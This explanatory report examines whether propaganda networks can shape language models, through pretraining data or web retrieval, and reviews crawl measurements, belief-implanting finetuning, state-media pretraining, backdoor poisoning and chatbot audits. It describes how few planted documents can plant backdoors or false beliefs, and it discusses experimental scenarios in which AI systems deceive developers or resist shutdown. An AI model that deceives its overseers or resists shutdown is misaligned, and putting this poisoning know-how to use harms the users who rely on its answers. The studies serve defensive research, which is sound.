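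The dates cast doubt on whether all these documents belong to the Pravda network. The oldest sites in the wider operation go back to 2013, but the sites with "pravda" in their addresses began in 2023, so they cannot account for almost 880,000 documents in 2020. The number for 2024 is also hard to reconcile with DFRLab's finding that the archive held 37 articles from the English site that November. Brandizzi did not analyse English text, so the two counts cover different sites, but it would be odd for the crawler to collect nearly two million pages from the rest of the network and so few from its English edition.

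The search more likely caught legitimate newspapers. Pravda is the name of a leading Slovak daily, and Ukrainska Pravda is one of Ukraine's best-known independent news sites. Ukrainian made up 34.1% of the documents and Slovak 33.6%. Brandizzi reads this as a sign that the network targets countries in or near the war zone, but a Slovak newspaper with a large online archive would also produce a high Slovak share, even though the language has only about five million speakers. Brandizzi first searched for any address that contained "pravda", then adopted the list of domains. The post does not include the list, so readers cannot check whether these newspapers are on it.

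Brandizzi also measured how closely the documents resembled phrases typical of Russian propaganda, such as "liberation of Donbas" and "Nazi regime in Kyiv". He used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. According to a footnote, only about 2.68% of the documents qualified as "hardcore propaganda". If that share held in 2024, roughly 53,000 documents from that year would qualify. Even this smaller figure is uncertain, because similarity in meaning doesn't reliably show a writer's position. For example, an article that debunks the claim about a Nazi regime uses much the same vocabulary as one that promotes it.

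Nemotron, a training set from the chip company NVIDIA, sorts documents by quality. Brandizzi found 21,998 documents from the listed domains in its high-quality part (30 per million) and 6,920 in its low-quality part (2 per million). If the documents in the high-quality part came from the Pravda network, quality filtering would have concentrated propaganda in the part that developers value most. But if many came from real newspapers, the filter worked as intended, because professional journalism should score well. Someone would have to read a sample of the 21,998 documents to tell which is true.

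### How much of the web is machine-written

Researchers have also measured how much web text is machine-written, whoever published it. The largest survey, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimated that language models had written or edited text on about 24% of pages by the end of that period. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

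Their main detector was Open Pangram, a small language model that its developer trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. To measure its false alarms, the researchers ran it on crawls from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any machine-written text, so nearly every page it flagged was a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. False alarms tended to cluster on particular sites, so the detector may have been reacting to page templates. On collections of known machine-written text, it caught about 72.5% of English documents but only 36.3% of those in other languages.

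If a detector's error rates are known, one can correct for them. Let *p* be the true share of machine-written pages, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate, which is one minus its specificity. The share of pages it flags is then *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose the detector flags 27% of English pages. With the error rates above, the true share is (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 33%. Visokay and colleagues used a statistical model that allows error rates to differ between kinds of page, and estimated the share at 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

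The correction depends on accurate estimates of the detectors' error rates. A second detector, Binoculars, was meant to provide an independent check on English pages, but it performed close to chance on web text in the researchers' calibration, so the estimates depend mostly on Open Pangram. The figure for languages other than English is especially uncertain because it relies on a single test collection with machine-written text from 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages in the survey were in languages that none of the test data covered. The false alarms seem well established. Open Pangram flagged 1,593 of 20,100 older pages, while Pangram 4, a stronger commercial detector, flagged two of the same pages.

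Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure from the same archive and the same open detector. Pew took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls and found signs of machine writing or editing on about 10% of those from July 2026. Pew did not correct this share for detector errors, but that explains little of the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021. With that as the false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 72.5%, the formula above raises Pew's result only to about 12%. Pew probably used a stricter cut-off, since Open Pangram flagged over four times as many of the older English-only pages in the survey by Visokay and colleagues. A stricter cut-off would also miss more machine-written pages, particularly those that a person wrote and a model edited.

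Most pages in a crawl are old, so the share of machine-written pages is higher among new ones. In Pew's sample, 35% of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed signs of machine writing, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. This figure may not hold for every kind of new page, because news articles and blog posts usually carry a date while many business pages do not. Visokay and colleagues cite two further estimates for new text, one by Dolezal and colleagues for English pages newly saved by the Internet Archive and one by the marketing firm Graphite for English articles in Common Crawl.

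| Estimate | Pages covered | Detector | Machine-written or edited | Correction for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | Open Pangram, with Binoculars for English | 24% | False alarms and misses |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars | 32.8% | False alarms and misses |
| Pew Research Center | English, July 2026 | Open Pangram | About 10% | None |
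| Pew Research Center | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | 35% | None |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | About 35% | None |
| Graphite | English articles, to early 2026 | Mean detector score | Nearly half | False alarms only |

Machines probably wrote or edited at least a third of new English web pages by 2026, though the exact share depends on how much editing counts. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .gov and .edu domains. They put it at 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6% on the most connected. They also cite Russell and colleagues, who found signs of machine writing in roughly 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, mostly in small local papers.

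Machine authorship by itself is therefore a poor sign of a campaign. About 58% of the pages Common Crawl captures contain enough text for these detectors. At that rate, the October 2026 crawl would include around 300 million pages that a machine wrote or edited. Even if the crawl held all 40,000 English Pravda pages, they would make up only about one in 7,500 of the pages flagged by a perfect detector.

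All these surveys describe the raw crawl, and filtering could raise or lower the share of machine-written text. It might well raise it when the quality classifier resembles the one behind DCLM-Baseline, which was trained on examples of good writing that came largely from language models.

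## Training experiments: what one-sided synthetic documents do to a model

To measure what one-sided text does to a model, researchers train a model on it and compare its answers with those of a similar model trained without it. Such experiments have changed what models say about facts, governments and how an AI should behave, sometimes by a lot. Most of them used a far higher proportion of one-sided text than a campaign could achieve on the open web, and the results depend heavily on that proportion.

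### Implanting a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false claims in language models through synthetic document finetuning, which means training a finished model further on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F.

The researchers started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model used this description to produce news articles, textbook chapters, academic papers and other documents. The final set had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens for a single claim. The researchers added an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on the mixture. They tested 24 claims, which differed in how strongly they conflicted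 with what the model had already learned.

| Kind of claim | Example of a false claim | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing about the event |
| Earlier news event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some text that contradicts the claim |
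| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that plainly contradicts the claim |

A model may repeat a claim without using it for anything else, so the researchers tested belief depth, or how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They looked at the claim's generality, robustness and internal representation.

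The tests of generality used tasks in which the claim mattered but the question did not mention it. For the cake claim, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The finetuned models usually applied the false claim in these tasks, though less reliably when it was egregious.

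To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its latest training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Most claims persisted, and the finetuned model often defended them with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers, the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

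A model could also learn to act as if a claim were true while still representing it internally as false. To check for this, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the numbers inside a model as it processes the statement. The probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter probe was used on a smaller model to look for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier news.

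The egregious claims were less stable. A model trained on documents describing gravity as an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

The results for events after the training data ended are weaker evidence that the documents changed the model's answers than the results for the other claims. The researchers had picked real events that surprised people, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and their false version was that the event had not happened. The original model's answers already tended to match the false version because it was more plausible.

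Slocum and colleagues also tried writing the false claim into the model's instructions, without any training. The model used the claim in tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Training on documents had a deeper effect than instructions.

A newer paper, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), supports this on a smaller model. The researchers trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim, and compared them with a single model trained to accept whatever claim appeared in its prompt. The 25 copies held on to their claims more firmly when a user pushed back. The researchers also translated the models' internal states into words and counted how often terms such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These terms were common when a copy processed false claims in general, but not when it processed the claim it had been trained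 on.

As a side effect, the training made the 25 copies worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. Their scores on general benchmarks stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the damage.

### Which features of the documents mattered

Slocum and colleagues varied the documents in several ways to learn what the effect depended on. The documents instilled the claims equally well whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. If this also holds in pretraining, a fake think tank's respectable name may help it with human readers and search engines but add little to its effect on a model.

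Realism also mattered little. The researchers' first documents were poor, with obvious signs of machine writing such as unfilled placeholders for names. Making them more realistic helped much less than stating the claim more directly and contradicting it less often.

Training on 40,000 paraphrases of one text changed the model's answers to direct questions as much as training on 40,000 varied documents did. But the model trained on paraphrases was much less likely to use the claim in indirect tasks. A campaign that relies on one template might therefore produce a model that repeats the campaign's message without reasoning from it.

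Far fewer different documents could be enough if the model saw each one several times. When the researchers used fewer documents but kept the amount of training the same, the model learned plausible claims about as well. For one egregious claim, though, agreement fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000. Pipelines such as the Allen Institute's repeat high-scoring web pages up to seven times, which could partly make up for a small number of planted pages.

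In the most surprising test, the researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. When the researchers asked the model about these documents, it easily identified them as untrustworthy. The sponsorship notice on the Hanover Institute's pages is much milder, so it might make little difference even if text extraction preserved it.

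The original Llama model also gave most samples of the ordinary synthetic documents high ratings for being machine-made, often nearly as high as those for the documents with a warning. It still adopted the ordinary documents' claims when trained on them. The ability to recognise machine-written text does not protect a model while it trains, although a developer could use that ability in a detector before training.

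Across several model families with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, agreement with the false claims stayed level or rose as model size increased.

These experiments concern isolated facts. Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test connected systems of belief or value judgements, which an ideological campaign would usually aim to change.

### State media and political answers

To test the political effect of real propaganda on a model, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with little Chinese in its training data, on Chinese newspaper articles that the central government had scripted. People wrote these articles, so the experiment is about one-sided text, not machine-written text specifically.

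The researchers trained two more versions for comparison. They trained one on other articles from state-controlled media that resembled the scripted ones in topic, date and length, and the other on Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding pages that overlapped with state-coordinated text. They then gave every version the same English-language training in answering questions, so that any difference came from the Chinese documents.

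Each version answered 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the one from a model that had received no extra Chinese text, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o chose the trained version's answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. This score doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were.

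The original model answered yes to the question "Is China an autocracy?", and so did the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. After training on 64,000 unscripted news articles, the model answered no and described the system as a hybrid. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it described China as a democratic country.

All three sets of documents, including the ordinary web pages, made the answers more favourable. The score of almost 80% overstates the effect of government scripting, because some of the change came from training on Chinese text of any kind. Scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news, which is the fairest comparison because both came from state-controlled media and covered similar events.

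The change was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some characters with Chinese, and it also affected answers in English. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues trained their models only on English documents, and the models gave the false answer just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why their results differ, but a political slant may be more tied to the language of its source than a plain factual claim is.

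Several features of the design favoured a large effect. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text that could offset the articles, and the extra training used only the articles. That training also came late, and models tend to retain more of what they were trained on recently, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. They present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not as a copy of how companies train their models. They also repeated it on Llama 3.1, a newer model.

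### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Finetuning experiments add planted text after a model has learned nearly everything else. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) at Geodesic Research added planted text during pretraining, which is closer to real conditions. They tested Hyperstition AI's idea that writing about AI shapes how models behave.

The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The baseline trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text (midtraining). Two other models received the same text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted as their developers and users would want. In the other model's documents, they made misaligned choices, such as deceiving people or resisting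 shutdown. For the fourth model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with more of the remaining text.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose, as the AI in the scenario, between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or its own. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the training documents included roughly 2,800 about similar situations. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so these scenarios tested whether the documents' effect extended beyond the situations they covered.

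The researchers also varied when models saw the synthetic documents. Some models saw none until after midtraining, when they trained on a final billion tokens, half of them synthetic. All the models then went through post-training, which turns a model into a chat assistant and here included safety examples.

| Model | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, unmatched scenarios | Matched scenarios after post-training |
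|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned documents only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The last column gives the results when the prompt told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. After post-training, the large effect of the aligned documents remained, but the smaller effect of spreading misaligned documents throughout training reversed.

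Documents about good behaviour cut misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, but the same quantity of documents about bad behaviour raised them by only six, and not at all on the unmatched scenarios. Part of the reason may be that the baseline was close to guessing. It made misaligned choices 45% of the time, random choices between two options would give 50%, and it had the strongest tendency of all the models to choose an answer by its position. The increase to 51% might mean only that the model had become slightly more random. The web also already contains many stories about dangerous AI, so more of them may have taught the model little new.

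However, the late documents pushed the rate to 74%, so a larger effect was clearly possible. The model that saw misaligned documents throughout also became less misaligned early in midtraining, even though it was still seeing them at the same rate. Tice and colleagues could not explain this. Each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, so they trained only one model for each condition and could not tell how much the results would vary by chance.

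The reversal after post-training may occur because a model trained on many clear examples of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for later safety training to suppress. When the misaligned documents came at the end, there was no reversal, and the model remained worse than the baseline. One-sided text introduced early can apparently have the opposite of its intended effect after safety training, but text introduced late may not.

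Filtering helped less than adding aligned documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because the aligned documents often show an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had seen hardly any examples of an AI making such a choice. Filtering barely reduced general ability, lowering the average score on seven benchmarks from 49% to 48%. The models trained with aligned documents scored 45% to 47%.

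Both sets of Hyperstition stories did much worse than the targeted documents. The researchers added either 881 million tokens of the rewritten novels or 346 million tokens of the angel stories during midtraining, to models whose training data they had filtered to remove other discussion of AI. The model trained on the angel stories made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered baseline when the prompt told it that it was one of the angels. But filtering alone had the same effect, so the stories may not have caused the improvement.

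The weak result likely has two causes. Most of a novel is about plot, scenery and other characters, so only a small part describes how an AI behaves. A friendly companion for Huckleberry Finn also has little in common with an AI deciding whether to deceive its developers. The targeted documents described situations close to those in the test, which probably explains some of their success. The number of tokens a propagandist produces is therefore a poor guide to their effect, because a large body of loosely relevant text may change a model less than a small body of text about the exact question.

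### Whether the count or the share matters

A campaign's pages would be a tiny fraction of a large pretraining corpus. Data poisoning means placing documents in training data to change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that, for one kind of poisoning, a larger corpus does not protect a model by making the poisoned documents a smaller fraction of the data.

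Their main experiment tested a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Here the behaviour was harmless, as the model produced gibberish. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

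The researchers studied only a few simple behaviours and did not test whether backdoors planted this way survive post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

A fixed number of documents would probably not be enough to change a model's belief. A rare trigger appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it from other documents. But documents that make a claim about an election or a war would have to outweigh everything else people have written about it.

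Suppose a corpus of *N* documents contains *n* planted documents and *m* documents that contradict them. The planted documents make up *n*/*N* of the whole corpus, but *n*/(*n* + *m*) of the relevant documents. For a rare trigger, *m* is close to zero, so the second ratio stays near 1 however large the corpus becomes. This would explain why the number of planted documents needed barely changed with the amount of clean text.

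For a well-known subject, a larger corpus usually contains more contradicting documents. If *m* doubles, the campaign must double *n* to keep the same ratio. For example, 500 planted pages would make up 96% of the pages on an obscure subject with 20 other pages, but only 0.5% on a subject with 100,000. Beliefs about obscure people and very recent events may therefore behave much like backdoors, while beliefs about well-covered subjects should not.

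Slocum and colleagues' results are consistent with this. False claims usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Adding more documents kept strengthening egregious claims, which contradict the most text from earlier training. The probability the original model assigned to a false answer also predicted fairly well how easily the claim would take hold. But the contradicting text came earlier in training, and the finetuning set contained little or none of it. In pretraining, a model would train on true and false accounts together.

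*Pravda in the pipeline* reported about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, which gives a realistic dose to compare with those in these experiments. If each page has 600 tokens and all of them enter a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they add up to 24 million tokens, or 0.00016% of the corpus. By coincidence, the 250 backdoor documents made up the same share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

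| Case | One-sided documents | Share of the text at that stage of training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues | 6,400 | 100% | Nearly 80% of answers more favourable to the Chinese government |
| Slocum and colleagues | 40,000 per claim | About 50% | Most plausible claims took hold |
| Tice and colleagues, misaligned documents at the end | Roughly 700,000 | 50% | Misaligned choices rose from 45% to 74% |
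| Tice and colleagues, misaligned documents throughout | About 7.4 million | 1% | Misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 250 | 0.00016% | The backdoor worked |
| Pravda example | 40,000 | 0.00016% | Unknown |

A campaign would need 150 billion tokens in the corpus, or 250 million pages of this length, to reach the 1% that Tice and colleagues used. The Pravda network would need about 30 years to publish that many pages, even at the 23,000 articles a day that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported for May 2025. A campaign could not publish enough to create a one-to-one mixture with the rest of the web.

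Judged by token count, the example looks more worrying, but only if all 40,000 pages promote the same claim. Together they contain 24 million tokens, more than the 20 million that Slocum and colleagues used to implant a claim. A news network covers many stories, however, and if its pages were spread evenly over 1,000 claims, each claim would have only 40 pages.

Filtering would further reduce the 40,000 pages to about 500, at the Allen Institute's overall survival rate of one web document in 80. The loss can be greater when it includes failures before the crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13% of attempts to insert text into web pages succeed in getting it into a training corpus.

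The effect of misaligned documents also depends on when the model sees them, which neither their count nor their share captures. Tice and colleagues found that 500 million tokens of these documents added at the end of training had a much larger effect than 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout it. The late documents made up less than 0.1% of all the text the model saw. A campaign could not easily exploit this, because developers decide when a model sees each page. But a developer who adds freshly crawled text in the last stage of training would have more reason to check it.

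A better test for beliefs would plant a fixed number of documents about a contested claim in pretraining, then vary both the unrelated text and the text that contradicts the claim. *Layer of Truth* (2025) covers part of this design. It continues a model's pretraining on true and false versions of the same statements, with false ones making up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%. This tests competition between opposing claims, but the training text contains nothing else, so it does not test dilution by the rest of the web. Even 10% is a high share for a false claim on most well-covered subjects.

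The evidence so far suggests that a few thousand planted pages are unlikely to overturn what a model has learned about a widely discussed subject. They could much more plausibly teach it a false claim about a minor official, a small company or a recent local event. A detector would then have to find perhaps several thousand pages about one narrow subject among billions of others.

### Whether the effect grows over time

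A small effect could become a large one if people publish what a model writes and later models train on it. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a trait and then training each new generation on text from the previous one. In the experiments with free-form documents, the traits were a mystical tone, misaligned behaviour and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares.

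The trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials, where substantial growth meant that the score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth generation or later. In most trials the trait stayed about the same or faded, and when it grew, the text usually became less coherent. Small changes in the number of documents often stopped the growth.

These experiments were tiny compared with pretraining, and each generation started again from the original model. They also left out human selection. On the web, people who like a message can publish the outputs that express it most strongly, which might keep a trait growing where automatic copying does not. The researchers found reliable growth in one setting that involves a form of selection, when they repeatedly trained the same model to prefer its own latest answers. Developers control that training, which happens after pretraining, so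 the publisher of a web campaign could influence it only indirectly.

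## Audits of deployed chatbots

Unlike researchers running a training experiment, someone who tests a public chatbot doesn't know which documents went into the model. The tester sees only the chatbot's answer, and the same false answer can have several causes. In early 2025, for example, when asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of ten leading chatbots explained why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, though he had not. A chatbot could have learned the story in training, found it moments earlier in a web search, or had no information and simply accepted the question's premise.

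Most chatbots can now search the web. Software finds relevant pages and adds their text to the model's input without changing the model itself. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval. A propaganda site can affect answers this way on the day it publishes, even if no developer trains on it, so screening pretraining data would not prevent that.

### Ways to separate training from retrieval

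The simplest method is to test chatbots with search turned off. The Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* The questions were in three languages, with neutral, biased or manipulative wording. The models had no web search or other tools, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, and those from the French company Mistral ranked in the bottom third. A Claude model judged the answers and might have favoured those that resembled its own, although Estonian disinformation experts validated its scoring.

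Even with search off, a good score doesn't mean that the pretraining data was clean, because developers can train a model to resist propaganda after pretraining. Testing a base model, as DFRLab did, removes that possibility. Another option is to compare models that share a base. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 with three versions that other developers trained further, two for Ukrainian users and one for Russian users. The Russian-oriented model rejected Russian narratives most strongly, and one of the Ukrainian-oriented models resisted them least when the questions were in Russian. A model's intended audience is evidently a poor guide to what it learned in training.

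Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change what it retrieves. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked models about territorial disputes and had them retrieve articles from different countries' state media. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the model retrieved, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Retrieving better sources can also improve answers. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that models performed well when given material from a curated fact-checking database, but urges caution about relying on commercial chatbots without one.

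Removing bad sources may not stop a chatbot from repeating their claims. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates the risk of disinformation on news sites, blocked 191 sites from the search results of Claude Sonnet 5. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the blocked sites turned up for 30 of 34 matched answers without the blocklist and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but the model may have found the same claims on other sites.

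### NewsGuard's audit and the reply

NewsGuard published the best-known audit in March 2025. Its analysts tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. They put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around safeguards. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

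The published percentages combine all three styles of prompt. The requests for misinformation account for 150 of the 450 responses, almost as many as the 151 responses that repeated a claim, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. But some failures followed plain questions. When NewsGuard asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, four chatbots said they had.

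The audit provides good evidence of retrieval, because 56 responses linked to Pravda articles containing false claims. But at least 95 of the 151 false responses had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of these. Others may have drawn on the Russian outlets and influencers whose stories the network copies. NewsGuard's summary refers to "retrieved data", but the report also describes propaganda saturating training data, which the audit did not test. Some press coverage did not make this distinction. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presents the flooding of training data as the finding. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the subject, since it launched a service alongside the audit to protect language models from foreign influence operations.

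Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on 22 April 2025, with ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They took five prompts from NewsGuard's report and wrote eight more, three about widely debunked claims and five about very specific claims in Pravda articles. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 responses. Only 21 responses, or 5%, supported a false claim.

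| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Prompts designed to produce misinformation | One third | No separate category |
| False claim with only a caution attached | Counted as misinformation | Counted only if the answer confirmed the claim |
| Responses that repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
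| Responses with links to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The two audits' failure rates differ much more than their rates of Pravda links. The choice of prompts cannot explain the whole gap in failure rates. NewsGuard's five prompts produced 160 of the 416 responses, so even if all 21 failures had come from them, the failure rate on those prompts would have been only 13%. The stricter definition of failure and the smaller set of chatbots probably each explain part of the remaining difference. Developers may also have corrected some answers in the weeks after NewsGuard's report.

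Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting chatbots as having repeated claims that they had flagged as disinformation. The second criticism is only partly fair. Under NewsGuard's rules, an answer that classified a claim as misinformation counted as a refutation, but one that repeated the claim and merely added a warning counted as a failure.

The audit's 416 responses contain little more information than one response for each of the 52 pairs of chatbot and prompt, because three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers each time, differing on only 3–4% of repeated prompts. Gemini was less consistent, differing on 17%, and also had the highest failure rate, at 13.5%.

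### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the failures to data voids, topics that few reliable pages cover. If an alleged laboratory in Armenia is mentioned only on a Pravda site, a chatbot that searches for it will find that site. All 34 responses with Pravda links came from the narrow prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's and 20 from the researchers' own. The three prompts on widely debunked claims produced 96 responses, none with Pravda links. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced such links across all kinds of prompts.

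That argument works better against a general takeover of search results than against grooming. A data void explains why a false page reached the chatbot, but the publisher may have meant it to get there. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies stories whether or not Western media have covered them. The cited links are also weak evidence about training data, since a model can repeat a claim it learned in training without citing anything.

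Tech Policy Press' *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* points out that voids can exist in training data too. Planted pages about an obscure subject could therefore reach an answer through either training data or search. Neither audit turned search off, which would have shown which route mattered for a particular claim.

### Audits from 2026

More recent audits report failure rates from 3% to about 70%. Much of this range comes from differences in which claims the researchers tested and what they counted as repeating a claim.

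For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. The questions covered 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, each in a neutral and a leading version, and none requested misinformation. The chatbots refuted the claims about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a refutation only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

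NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. It is hard to know whether a chatbot leaves users worse off without a comparison like this. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

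The claims in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in failed answers than in successful ones. This is consistent with retrieval causing the failures, though a claim that few reliable sites cover would also be harder to refute.

Demos, a British think tank, focused on one source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created and the European Union has sanctioned. The researchers collected 3,000 responses from five models, according to *AI Manipulation*, a page by the report's co-author Carl Miller. About one response in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The flyingpenguin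 blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about invented stories roughly one time in six, but disputes that this proves Russia designed the sites to manipulate AI.

GDI reported the highest rates, using questions built from known data voids because they were likely to produce bad answers. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated false or contested claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. But GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it included the source and a warning that the story was unconfirmed. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about a third of all its answers. Claude did so in 28%, or about a fifth of all its answers.

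GDI also asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The answers ranged from finding no evidence of this to stating it as settled fact. NewsGuard collected only one answer to each prompt, and a single answer can misrepresent how a chatbot usually responds.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, an audit of four models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations, reports the lowest rate of repeating false claims. The models repeated the fabrication in 3% of 2,268 responses and rejected it in 81%. The other 16% would have left a user unsure. The models rejected stories 93% of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked them, compared with 76% for other stories.

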